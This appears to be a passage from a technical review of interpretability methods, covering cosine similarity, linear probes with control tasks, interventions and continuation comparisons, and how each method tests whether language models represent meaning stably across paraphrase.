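The head's accuracy hardly fell as the two sentences differed more in grammar. In most structures, the verb attended more to the agent than to the patient, wherever the agent appeared in the sentence. BERT evidently computes who did what to whom at some point, even though its sentence vectors reflect little of it.

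The hidden-state analysis also used only a single token, while the attention analysis used the weights connecting the content words. The hidden states of those words might contain role information that the single token's hidden state lacks, and Denning and colleagues leave this open.

Subtracting the hidden states may also have made the task harder. Suppose a state has +1 along some direction for one assignment of roles and −1 for the other. The difference is 0 for a pair with the same roles, and +2 or −2 for a pair with reversed roles, depending on which sentence comes first. A linear classifier has a single boundary, so it can separate 0 from +2 or from −2 but not from both. If both orders are equally common, its accuracy cannot exceed 75%, even with a perfect encoding. The 99.5% result shows that this limit did not always apply. Taking the absolute value of each coordinate of the difference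 would remove the limit.

### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe can also succeed for the wrong reason. Even a linear probe has 4,096 weights to adjust if the hidden state has 4,096 coordinates. With 1,000 training sentences, it can usually fit any labels perfectly, including random ones, so its accuracy on the training data is not evidence that the hidden states encode meaning. Testing on new sentences helps, but the probe may still have memorised something that recurs in them, such as individual words.

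Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018 built on recurrent networks, for parts of speech, using a set of 45 tags. For the control task, they drew a random tag for each distinct word and attached it to every occurrence of that word. If "dog" drew the tag for past-tense verbs, it kept that tag in every sentence. These labels have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

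selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, much narrower | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The network with a hidden layer was only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on real tags but far better at memorising random ones, so its small advantage may come from its greater capacity. Narrowing the hidden layer made the network more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. The most popular way of restraining probes was dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

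Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to recover from the second layer, so the probe there had to rely more on what the model had computed. A recurrent network with random parameters, running on ELMo's word vectors, reached 96.3% accuracy with a selectivity of 20.6, so by accuracy alone the second layer would seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

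*Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes the assumption that only the probe can learn a control task. It tested a method that turns probing into a prompt for the model, and the method predicted random tags with 74.48% accuracy. It was the least selective of the probes compared, although another test in the paper had indicated that it was the least able to learn a task by itself. Hidden states encode which word they belong to, so they already partly contain a label that depends only on the word. Low selectivity is a warning that a probe could be using word identity, but it does not prove that the probe did so on the real task.

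The most likely shortcut for a paraphrase probe is word overlap, which a control task can test for. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this kind of control for a different shortcut. It trained probes to predict which hidden states from a written chain of reasoning would work when transferred into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which left position as the only useful clue. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better than this control, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B. A researcher probing for paraphrase could similarly shuffle the labels among pairs with equal word overlap. If the real probe does no better than one trained on the shuffled labels, overlap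 is enough to explain its success.

### What an untrained network can support

Limiting what the probe can compute does not solve every problem, because a probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that a linear probe can recover almost any smooth property of an input from a large enough set of random nonlinear functions of that input. In a simulation, they generated inputs from two underlying numbers and passed them through a small network. With about 100 units, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly, whether or not the network had been trained.

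Kutluozen and colleagues distinguished trained from untrained networks by reversing the direction of a probe, predicting the network's features from the two underlying numbers. With 1,024 units, the two numbers explained about 20% of the variance in the untrained network's features. They explained 99% in a network trained with a penalty on large weights and 78% in one trained without it. The researchers went on to study vision models, but the calculation applies to any set of vectors.

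For sentences, reverse prediction measures how much of the geometry a property accounts for, which a probe's accuracy does not measure. Suppose each topic adds a component of length 20 in its own direction, these components average to zero, and compliance adds +1 or −1 on a separate axis. A probe detects compliance perfectly, but compliance explains only 1/401 of the total variance, or about 0.25%. Reporting both figures shows that the distinction is present but hardly affects the cosine.

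### Labels with a shortcut

The way researchers create a probe's classes can introduce a difference unrelated to the property of interest. For example, in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained two variants of each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters, using LoRA, a method that adds a small set of new parameters to a model. One variant learned from correct answers to questions and the other from plausible but incorrect ones. The probe's two classes were the hidden states of these variants, labelled "honest" and "dishonest". The probe therefore had to tell two modified models apart, and the design did not require either model to represent the truth and conceal it.

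A linear probe did this almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.9997 in every model. The same procedure gave between 0.72 and 0.84 on the models before this training.

Zolfaghari then trained two more variants of each model on random subsets of data unrelated to honesty. A probe distinguished these almost as well, with AUCs of about 0.99 to 1.00 from the first layer onwards, so any two rounds of training evidently leave traces that a probe can detect. The direction that separated these control variants overlapped little with the "honesty" direction, and the average cosine between them was mostly below 0.05. But removing the control direction still made the honesty probe less confident, so the two signals were not fully separate.

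The control experiment initially had another shortcut. Short or formulaic answers produced identical or nearly identical averaged vectors, and random splitting put copies in both the training and the test data, so a probe could match a test vector to its copy. Zolfaghari solved this by keeping each cluster of duplicates on one side of the split. Paraphrase experiments need the same precaution, since several versions of one message can have very similar vectors.

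### Probes on reworded text

Zolfaghari also tested the probes on new text without retraining them. The original questions came from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. The new text was questions from MMLU, a benchmark of school and university subjects, and three reworded versions of 106 TruthfulQA questions. The first version replaced individual words, the second changed the sentence structure, and the third was translated into another language and back.

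| Model | Original wording, AUC | MMLU, AUC | Reworded questions, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.579–0.593 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.548–0.554 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.524–0.530 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1.000 | 0.994–0.999 | 0.550–0.571 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.9997 | 0.913 | 0.544–0.562 |

Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on the surface wording of the questions. This is hard to accept as a full explanation, because the probes still worked on MMLU questions, which differ from the training questions in wording, topic and difficulty. Replacing a few words also did about as much damage as translating a question twice.

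A change in the model variants may explain part of the drop. Zolfaghari notes that the original computing environment was lost, and that the variants in the rewording test may have been trained with different settings from those in the main experiment. If the probe had partly learned features specific to one round of training, it would fail on differently trained variants even without rewording. Running the same variants on the original questions would separate the effect of rewording from the effect of changing the variants. Until that is done, the result is a strong reason to be cautious about near-perfect AUCs, but weaker evidence about the effect of paraphrase.

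*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports much better transfer in a single model, Qwen2 7B, which was given correct and incorrect answers. A probe trained on the original answers to some TruthfulQA questions reached an AUC of 0.926 on reworded answers to other questions. However, the rewording only added an opening such as "The answer is:" or "Simply put", which is much easier to handle than new vocabulary or grammar.

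Robustness can also vary between models. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) used linear probes to study how models encode whether a statement is true, and varied the wording of the question between "True/False", "Valid/Invalid" and "Yes/No". The results were stable in Llama 3.1 but changed considerably in Gemma 2, especially in the earlier layers.

### Failed transfer or lost information?

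When a probe fails on new wording, the information may have moved to a different direction or disappeared. Retraining the probe on the new wording can distinguish these cases. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this for truthfulness in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, using ten models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. They altered true and false statements, then trained and tested new probes on the altered versions.

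The alterations included typing errors, stray punctuation, unusual word order in the manner of the film character Yoda, negation, and translation into French and Spanish. To measure how unfamiliar each version was, Haller and colleagues used perplexity, which is high when the model gives the tokens of a text low probabilities. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp[−(1/N) × the sum of log P(token | earlier tokens)].

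On simple statements in their original form, probes of Llama 3.1 8B had AUCs of at least 0.96. AUC fell as perplexity rose for most models and on all four datasets. Failed transfer cannot explain the decline, because the probes were trained on the altered text. True and false statements had become harder to separate in the hidden states. The decline was steepest for Llama 3.1 70B and almost absent for Gemma 3 4B, so greater scale did not prevent it.

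Translation and negation did not follow the pattern. Translation barely changed the perplexity but lowered the AUC substantially. Translated sentences tend to have similar hidden states in the middle layers, so hidden states can be similar overall across languages even when they separate true from false statements less well. Negation affected neither the perplexity nor the AUC, although Levinstein and Herrmann had earlier found that truthfulness probes trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. Haller and colleagues infer that the information survives negation but that the earlier probes did not locate it.

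Most of these alterations are not paraphrases in the ordinary sense. Haller and colleagues explain that it is difficult to automatically produce natural rewordings that preserve the meaning and are also unfamiliar to the model. Their results are therefore better evidence about damaged or unusual text than about fluent restatements.

### Using a probe and cosine together

Researchers can test both methods together by training a probe on one wording, applying it to another, and measuring cosines on the same test sentences. For example, the probe could be trained to detect whether an instruction calls for compliance. The training sentences could be "The rules must be followed with care", "The rules must be broken with care", and similar pairs about many other subjects. The test sentences should use new subjects and new verbs, as in "We must carefully observe the guidelines" and "We must carefully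 ignore the guidelines". If they reused "followed" and "broken", the probe could succeed by detecting those verbs.

The researcher should also test more than one kind of rewording, because a probe may handle synonyms but fail on passives. One way to check for this is to leave whole constructions out of the probe's training data and test it on them, as Denning and colleagues did.

Each test message needs three sentences: an original in the training wording, a paraphrase, and a contrast sentence that keeps most of the original's words but has a different correct label. The probe passes on a message only if it labels all three correctly. A probe that always gives the same label never passes, and one that labels at random passes one time in eight. A probe that responds to overall wording would also fail, because it would give the original and the contrast sentence the same label.

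Accuracy alone can exaggerate a probe's failure on paraphrases. Suppose the probe gives compliant and non-compliant originals scores of 1 and −1, but gives their paraphrases 4 and 2. With a boundary at 0, it labels every paraphrase as compliant and is right half the time. The AUC is still 1, because paraphrasing raised every score by 3 and the compliant paraphrases still score higher. Researchers should therefore report both accuracy and AUC, and retrain the probe on paraphrases if the AUC is also low.

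The probe needs the same baselines as cosine, since it can learn from static word vectors alone that "observe" resembles "follow".

Finally, the researcher compares the probe's results with the cosines. If the contrast sentence is closer to the original than the paraphrase is, but the probe labels all three correctly, the model encodes the distinction in a direction that stays the same across rewordings and has little effect on overall similarity. Reverse prediction then measures the size of that effect. If the paraphrase is closer but the probe fails even after retraining, the similarity probably comes from topic or some other aspect of the message, and the probe found no linear trace of the distinction in the hidden states. In a related approach, Dasgupta and colleagues fit whole subspaces to labelled paraphrases and then test those subspaces by intervention.

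### Which method suits which question

| Question | Suitable method | Most important check |
|---|---|---|
| Are paraphrases closer together than unrelated sentences? | Cosine similarity | Compare with word overlap and an untrained network |
| Does meaning affect overall similarity more than wording does? | Cosine similarity with contrast pairs | Control word overlap and construction |
| Do sentences keep the same neighbours after rewording? | Neighbour-rank similarity | Use the same number of sentences in every condition |
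| Do the hidden states contain a particular distinction? | Linear probe | Add a control task and an untrained network |
| Does the model encode the distinction in the same way across wordings? | Probe trained on one wording and tested on another | Use new messages, new words and contrast sentences |
| Has rewording moved the distinction or removed it? | Probe retrained on the new wording | Compare its AUC with the original probe's |
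| How much of the geometry does the distinction account for? | Reverse prediction | Report the share of variance beside the probe's accuracy |
| Does the model use the distinction? | Intervention | Compare with a change of equal size in another direction |

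## Testing whether the model uses what the vectors share

A probe can find a distinction in a model's hidden states even if nothing later in the model depends on it. To learn whether the model uses the distinction, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see how the output changes. Reports of high similarity between paraphrases often conflate four claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could be true instead |
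|---|---|---|
| The vectors of paraphrases are close | High cosines for paraphrase pairs | All the model's vectors are close |
| They are closer than suitable controls | A lead over contrast pairs with equal word overlap, and over baselines without a trained model | The lead comes from something else that paraphrases share, such as construction |
| They carry the meaning in a form that is stable across wordings | Directions found with some wordings that separate meanings in new wordings | Later layers ignore those directions |
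| The model uses that form to produce its output | A change along those directions alters the output as the new meaning predicts, and an equal change elsewhere does not | The change puts the model in a state that it never reaches on its own |

The claims in the table run from weakest to strongest, but a later claim can be true even if an earlier one is false. A model could rely on a small component of the vector that encodes who did what to whom, even if its contrast pairs have higher cosines than its paraphrases. Failing a cosine test therefore doesn't rule out that the model uses what the vectors share. Neither passing one nor editing the vectors without running the rest of the model shows that it does. Acevedo and colleagues removed the part that a sentence shares with its translations and measured the similarity of the edited vectors, so their result is about what the vectors contain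 and doesn't show whether that part affects the model's output.

### Finding directions that follow meaning

Dasgupta and colleagues tested the last two claims together. They used 1,400 groups of sentences from 13 domains, 57,400 sentences in all. Each group has one original, 20 paraphrases, ten sentences that change a detail and ten that change the topic. For example, one original is "What is the official language of France?", and one of its paraphrases is "Which language holds official status in France?". Changing a detail gives "What is the national currency of France?", and changing the topic gives "What is the longest river in South America?". In nine models with 4 to 16 billion parameters, they used half of each group's variants to find directions and the other half to test them.

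For each variant, they subtracted the original's last-token hidden state from the variant's, which gives a difference vector Δ. They then averaged the matrices ΔΔᵀ, once over the paraphrases to get S_para and once over the changed meanings to get S_mean. For a direction v of length 1, vᵀS_para v is the average squared distance that paraphrasing moves the state along v. The method looks for directions with a high ratio

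λ(v) = vᵀ S_mean v / vᵀ (S_para + εI) v,

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The directions that solve this problem satisfy S_mean v = λ (S_para + εI) v, which mathematicians call a generalised eigenvalue problem.

Suppose that paraphrasing moves the state by an average squared distance of 9 along one direction and 0.04 along a second, while changing the meaning moves it by 10 along the first and 4 along the second. If we ignore ε, the ratio of movement from meaning to movement from paraphrasing is 1.1 for the first direction and 100 for the second. Principal component analysis would rank the first direction higher, because the states vary most along it. Dasgupta and colleagues' method ranks the second higher, because almost all the movement along it comes from changes in meaning.

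They kept the 32 directions with the highest ratios and split each hidden state into the part along those directions (the kept part) and the remainder (the discarded part). They made a separate split for each group, layer and model. The leading ratios generally rose with depth, and the separation was clearest in the middle and late layers.

### What the swaps changed

Dasgupta and colleagues took the vector between two groups' average states and computed the share of its squared length outside the kept directions. This share, which they call projection energy, was between 1.05% and 2.31% in the groups they list, so the kept directions captured nearly all the difference between groups. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, 32 random directions would leave about 99% of the squared length outside.

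The intervention replaces one part of the original's last-token state with the same part from a donor sentence. For the kept part, the new state is

h′ = h + (donor's kept part − original's kept part).

The model then runs its remaining layers on h′, and the KL divergence measures how much the next-token probabilities change. The table gives the range across the nine models, with each model's values averaged over the four layers with the highest ratios. The last row covers one of the three groups for which the paper lists such results.

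| Donor | Swapping the kept part | Swapping the discarded part |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.034–0.052 | 0.118–0.149 |
| Changed meaning, same group | 0.337–0.427 | 0.109–0.138 |
| Sentence from another group | 0.974–0.986 | 0.019–0.089 |

If a model gives each of two possible next words a probability of 50%, a divergence of 0.04 would shift the probabilities to about 64% and 36%. A divergence of 0.36 would shift them to about 86% and 14%, and a divergence of 0.98 to about 96% and 4%.

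In the kept part, a changed meaning thus had 8 to 10 times the effect of a paraphrase. In the discarded part, by contrast, paraphrases disturbed the output slightly more than changed meanings did. Dasgupta and colleagues found a similar contrast with 200 short reasoning problems, such as working out that Maya lives in Canada from the facts that she lives in Brookfield and Brookfield is in Canada. Swapping the kept part gave average divergences of 0.353 to 0.391 in layers 3 to 5, compared with 0.064 to 0.080 for the discarded part.

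They also used the kept parts to identify which model a set of states came from. This worked in 95% of cases for four unmodified models, compared with 86% when the directions came from principal components. The method is detecting differences between models' coordinate systems, so this result is weak evidence about whether one model treats paraphrases alike.

### Why the swaps do not settle the matter

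The method fits its directions to sentences already labeled as paraphrases or changed meanings, so it belongs with trained probes rather than with untrained cosine similarity. It also uses very few sentences. Ten paraphrases give ten difference vectors, and a space of 4,096 dimensions has thousands of directions along which all ten have zero component. Only ε limits the ratio along those directions, so high ratios would appear even if the vectors were random. Therefore, only the results on the held-out sentences count as evidence.

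The experiment does not rule out a simpler explanation for those results. Dasgupta and colleagues chose the directions because paraphrasing moves the state very little along them. If new paraphrases resemble the old ones, swapping in their kept part changes the state only slightly, and a small change usually has a small effect, whatever the direction represents. For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. A changed meaning that moved the state three times as far as a paraphrase would therefore produce about nine times the divergence, which is close to what they found. A fairer test would scale both changes to the same length and compare them with changes of that length along random directions or principal components. The paper compares its method with principal components on projection energy and model identification, but not on the swaps.

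The projection energies are also hard to explain. Ten changed meanings can give at most ten directions with a ratio above zero, so 22 of the 32 kept directions should be arbitrary. Those ten are combinations of the 20 difference vectors from the paraphrases and changed meanings. Principal component analysis of the same sentences with 32 components would keep everything those 20 vectors span, so it should leave no more outside than the ten useful directions do. Yet the reported figures show it leaving far more, such as 0.732 against the method's 0.0025 in one layer of a Llama model. Perhaps the researchers pooled more sentences than they describe or built the comparison differently, but until someone reproduces these energies, they are weak support for the geometry. It is also surprising that nine models with different vocabularies gave between-group divergences within about 1% of one another,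 since KL divergence has no upper limit.

Swapping in the discarded part of a paraphrase's hidden state changed the model's output about three times as much as swapping in the kept part. Rewording therefore affects what these models predict next, mostly through the discarded part. Dasgupta and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the discarded part mixes surface form with leftover meaning.

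The sentences are synthetic, and most changes of meaning replace a content word, such as "language" with "currency". A separate stress test included negation, swapped roles and changed quantifiers, but the paper gives only projection energies for these. The energy was 0.0122 for harmless rewordings and 0.0123 for clear changes of meaning, in neighbouring layers, so it did not distinguish between them. The swap experiment needs repeating on the stress-test sentences.

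Finally, KL divergence measures how much the output changed but not whether it changed in the right direction. If the donor sentence places Brookfield in France, the swap should make the model more likely to answer "France", but the divergence would also be large if the swap made the model answer "Peru" or produce nonsense.

### Steering in one language with words from another

Wu and colleagues predicted the direction of the change before intervening. They started from the finding that translations have similar hidden states in the middle layers. They reasoned that if the model works in a shared space there, a vector taken from English words should steer its output in Spanish or Chinese.

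They ran "Good" and "Bad" through the model, subtracted one hidden state from the other at a middle layer, and added a multiple of the difference to the states at the beginning of a new text. They had the model continue 1,000 Spanish and 1,000 Chinese openings and scored the sentiment of the results. For comparison, they computed the same difference for "Bueno" and "Malo" and for the corresponding Chinese words. In both Llama 2 and Llama 3, the English words shifted the sentiment in the intended direction about as well as words in the language of the text, usually without a significant loss of fluency or relevance.

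The researchers took the vectors from the middle of the model rather than using the ones it uses to score "Good" and "Bad" as next words. Static word vectors in different languages already line up to some extent, so those scoring vectors might work in Spanish even without a shared space in the middle layers.

Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment required a more exact change. Given "4=1+", the model would normally continue with "3". They computed a vector from English sentences about numbers and added it at the plus sign to lower the next number by one. The intended output was "2+1", which gives the reduced number and then corrects the sum. At the best strength, the model did this in more than 90% of 846 expressions. The strong evidence is that a vector computed from English number words reliably lowered the digit by one in a formula that contained no English. The correction is weaker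 evidence, because any model that can add is likely to write "+1" after "4=1+2".

Similar interventions worked on code and images. With the words "start" and "end", the researchers got Llama 2 to expand up to 67% of 159 one-argument calls to Python's range function into the two-argument version. In Chameleon, a model that processes images and text, they replaced the states for one coloured area of a two-colour image with a vector computed from the names of two colours. To count as a success, the model had to report the new colour and still name the untouched one correctly, which ruled out the possibility that the vector simply made it say the new word everywhere. The success rate reached more than 80% over 48 combinations.

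These experiments meet the standard for use better than the swaps do, because the output changed as the researchers had specified. But they changed only a single attribute, such as sentiment or a number. A model could share a direction for "good" across languages and still represent much of a sentence's meaning separately in each. Wu and colleagues did not intervene on agent and patient roles, explaining that the opening of a sentence usually allows only one role to come next. Their interventions therefore do not test the distinction between these roles, on which cosine similarity fails most clearly.

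### A possible test for roles

A role intervention becomes possible if the model has to answer a question after the sentence. Take the prompt "It was the lawyer who saved the author. The person in danger was the", to which the right continuation is "author". The researcher computes a role vector from two other constructions, using the hidden state at each sentence's full stop:

r = ½ { [h(The author saved the lawyer) − h(The lawyer saved the author)] + [h(The lawyer was saved by the author) − h(The author was saved by the lawyer)] }

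Both brackets change the meaning from the lawyer saving the author to the author saving the lawyer. The first also moves the author to the front of the sentence and the second moves the lawyer there, so the effects of noun order roughly cancel. If the model has and uses a representation of roles that is stable across constructions, adding r at the full stop in the prompt should make "lawyer" more likely and "author" less likely.

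Subtracting the second bracket instead of adding it gives a control vector in which the roles cancel and noun order remains. The researcher should scale this vector and a random one to the length of r. The test also needs many pairs of people and many verbs, and the researcher should choose the layer and strength using sentences that are not in the test.

If r has no effect at the full stop, the result will be hard to interpret. The words after the full stop can still attend to "lawyer", "saved" and "author", so the model may get the answer from those words and never use the full stop's state. Denning and colleagues' results for attention in BERT make this a real possibility. The researcher should therefore repeat the intervention at the nouns and the verb before concluding that the model does not use such a representation.

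### When rewording changes the answer

If models use a representation of meaning that stays the same when a question is reworded, they should usually give the same answer to both versions. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) measured this with about 600 multiple-choice science questions. Two models with 7 billion parameters each answered the questions in their original wording and again after the other model had paraphrased them, with the answer options unchanged.

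| Model answering | Questions | Original wording | Paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Easier | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Harder | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | Easier | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B | Harder | 0.75 | 0.69 |

Accuracy fell by 0.06 to 0.10. Some wrong answers also became right, so more answers changed than these differences show. But Navarro Carranza checked paraphrases by hand and found that some had added or dropped information, and a different answer to such a question is not an error. The original questions may also have been in the training data, which would raise the score for the original wording only. The models are small by current standards, and the drop may be larger or smaller in newer ones.

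The study did not record hidden states, but its results could have occurred even if the vectors were close. A model's later layers, like a trained probe, can use a difference between vectors that barely affects their cosine.

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) looked inside models whose answers changed with the wording or layout of the prompt. The models had to count how many times a word such as "apple" appeared in a list. With ten repetitions separated by spaces, the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 always answered 8 and the 3-billion-parameter version always answered 14. The larger model correctly answered 10 when commas, line breaks or vertical bars separated the words, although the words themselves were the same.

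Venkatesh followed the answer through the layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to a hidden state from an earlier layer and gives the token the model would predict from it. The table shows the predicted number just before layer 26 of the 3-billion-parameter model for five wordings of the instruction, labelled as in the paper. The correct answer is always 10.

| Wording | Favoured number before layer 26 | Final answer |
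|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 14 |
| "How many" | 10 | 10 |
| "List first" | 8 | 8 |
| "Tally" | 8 | 10 |
| "Simple" | 8 | 8 |

Two wordings that favoured 10 at that point led to different answers, as did wordings that favoured 8. A test that compared only the favoured number would have classified the original and "how many" versions as equivalent just before the model treated them differently. Their full hidden states must have differed, since the rest of the model turned them into different outputs. Venkatesh did not measure their cosine similarity, and five wordings in one model are too few to show how common this is.

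In the 1-billion-parameter model, a linear probe recovered the number of words in the list almost perfectly from the first layer onwards (R² above 0.99). But the logit lens, applied to the same states, ranked 12 highest before layer 14 for every list length tested from 8 to 15. The feed-forward network in layer 14 then changed the top-ranked number to 8. Venkatesh concludes that the model represents the count correctly but fails to pass it on to the output.

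The probe result needs some caution because it rests on 13 prompts with the same template. A longer list always meant a longer prompt, so the probe may have detected the length of the input. The causal evidence is also mixed. Switching off the feed-forward network in layer 14 changed the answer from 8 to 16 for lists of 12 and 15 words but had no effect for lists of 9 to 11. That network clearly contributes to some of the errors, but switching it off never corrected a wrong answer.

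Other work links geometry to behaviour by correlation. *From Associations to Activations* found a match between hidden states and word associations. This makes it more plausible that the geometry affects behaviour, but the hidden states and the associations could both come from the same training texts without one producing the other.

### The same function with different geometry

How far can similarity between hidden states and behaviour come apart in principle? Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out the answer for networks with two layers and no nonlinear step. Such a network computes its output from an input x as

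ŷ = W₂W₁x,

and its hidden state is h = W₁x. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves every output unchanged, but it turns each hidden state into Qh. This is a more general form of the rescaling that makes cosine arbitrary in Steck and colleagues' recommender models.

The hidden state can also contain components that don't affect the output. Suppose W₂ uses only the first coordinate, and two inputs have the hidden states (1, 5) and (1, −5). Their cosine similarity is −0.92, but the network gives the same output for both. Braun and colleagues describe every set of weights that solves a given task with the lowest possible error, and show that most of the freedom to choose among these weights remains even for tasks with a rich structure. In one example, they arranged the hidden states of a set of items in the shape of an elephant, and the network still answered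 correctly.

This freedom disappears if we allow only the solutions with the smallest total squared weights, ‖W₁‖² + ‖W₂‖². These solutions drop coordinates such as the 5 and −5, which increase the total but contribute nothing to the output. The remaining hidden states are unique up to rotation and reflection, which do not affect cosine. Their similarities then depend only on the training data, though they reflect similarities among the inputs as well as the task.

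Braun and colleagues also asked what might push a network towards solutions whose geometry is determined by the data. Neither good performance on new data nor tolerance of noise in the inputs requires such solutions, but tolerance of noise in the weights favours them. This suggests one reason similarity might be informative in real models, since common training methods favour small weights or robust solutions to some extent.

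The theorems do not cover language models, but the researchers showed by experiment that similar freedom exists in a nonlinear network. They reshaped the hidden states of a small network that recognises handwritten digits without changing how it classified any of the training images. Nobody has shown how much freedom ordinary training leaves in a Transformer. Still, the result means that one cannot assume in general that two inputs have close hidden states because the network treats them alike, or that the network treats them alike because their hidden states are close.

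### Comparing continuations instead of vectors

Another test that requires no training compares the model's predictions of what comes next instead of the geometry of its hidden states. Liu, Trager and colleagues proposed it in *Meaning Representations from Trajectories in Autoregressive Models* (ICLR 2024). They represent the meaning of a text by the probabilities the model assigns to its possible continuations. On this view, two texts mean the same to the model if every continuation is about as likely after one as after the other.

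One simple way to compare texts x and y is to sample continuations t₁ to t_n after each of them, pool the samples, and compute

D(x, y) = (1/n) × the sum of |log P(tᵢ | x) − log P(tᵢ | y)|.

D is 0 when two sentences have the same continuation probabilities. Rescaling the hidden states doesn't change D as long as the output stays the same. The test requires only probabilities, which some commercial services provide even though they hide the model's internal vectors.

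Continuations can also capture entailment, the relation in which one sentence guarantees the truth of another. "A dog is in the garden" entails "An animal is in the garden", but the reverse does not hold. Since cos(u, v) always equals cos(v, u), cosine cannot express this difference. Continuation probabilities can, because the general sentence leaves open possibilities that the specific one excludes. These numbers are invented:

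| Continuation | After "A dog is in the garden" | After "An animal is in the garden" |
|---|---|---|
| It is barking | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| It is purring | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| It is asleep | 0.49 | 0.50 |

The KL divergence from the dog sentence to the animal sentence is 0.30, because everything that is likely after "dog" is at least fairly likely after "animal". In the other direction it is 0.64, mainly because purring is likely after "animal" and very unlikely after "dog". The divergence is lower from the specific sentence to the general one.

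Wording also affects the comparison. A formal sentence leads to formal continuations, and a name mentioned last is more likely to come up next, so paraphrases can have different continuations and contrast pairs can have similar ones. Researchers therefore still need controlled word overlap and contrast pairs. Short continuations may also miss a difference in meaning. The next word may well be the same after "The lawyer saved the author." and "The author saved the lawyer." The difference in meaning may affect the probabilities only when the text goes on to mention a reward or an apology. This also limits swap experiments that measure only the next token. A direct question after each sentence, as in the role test above, can bring out the difference.

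Continuations are part of the model's output, so they cannot show which hidden states the model used or at what layer. But they allow a much more specific prediction about an intervention than that it will cause a large divergence. If a researcher swaps in the supposed meaning of another sentence, the model's continuations should become more like that sentence's continuations.

### When training rewards matching states

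Similarity is more informative when the model wasn't trained to produce it. Wu and colleagues make this point about images and captions. The models they tested learned to predict tokens, whereas CLIP, an earlier system, was trained to give an image and its caption similar vectors, so finding such vectors in CLIP would show only that the training had worked.

The same applies if a developer wants a language model to respond consistently to reworded prompts and therefore rewards matching hidden states. For a prompt x and its paraphrase x′, the training objective might be

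loss = prediction error + β ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖²,

where β sets the weight of the penalty. The model could reduce the penalty by actually discarding irrelevant wording. It could also shrink the difference and magnify it again later. Suppose that two prompts have the states (20, 1) and (20, −1), and that a later layer multiplies the second coordinate by 1. If training shrinks the second coordinate to 0.01 and −0.01 and raises the later weight to 100, the penalty falls by a factor of 10,000 while the model goes on treating the prompts as differently as before. The cosine rises from 0.995 to almost exactly 1. Weight penalties and the normalisation in each layer would make this harder in a real Transformer, but they would not rule it out.

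Such training can also make the vectors of contrast pairs more similar. The penalty applies only to pairs the developer has labelled as paraphrases, and training may reduce it by weakening a direction that other distinctions depend on. Only the prediction error discourages this, and only where the distinction helps predict the training text.

A high cosine at the penalised layer, for the kinds of rewording used in training, is therefore almost no evidence that the model represents the meaning stably. Researchers testing such a model should use kinds of rewording absent from its training, include contrast pairs, and examine layers and tokens that the penalty did not cover. They should also check whether the model's answers have become more consistent across paraphrases while still differing for contrast pairs, since a penalty on hidden states does not guarantee either.
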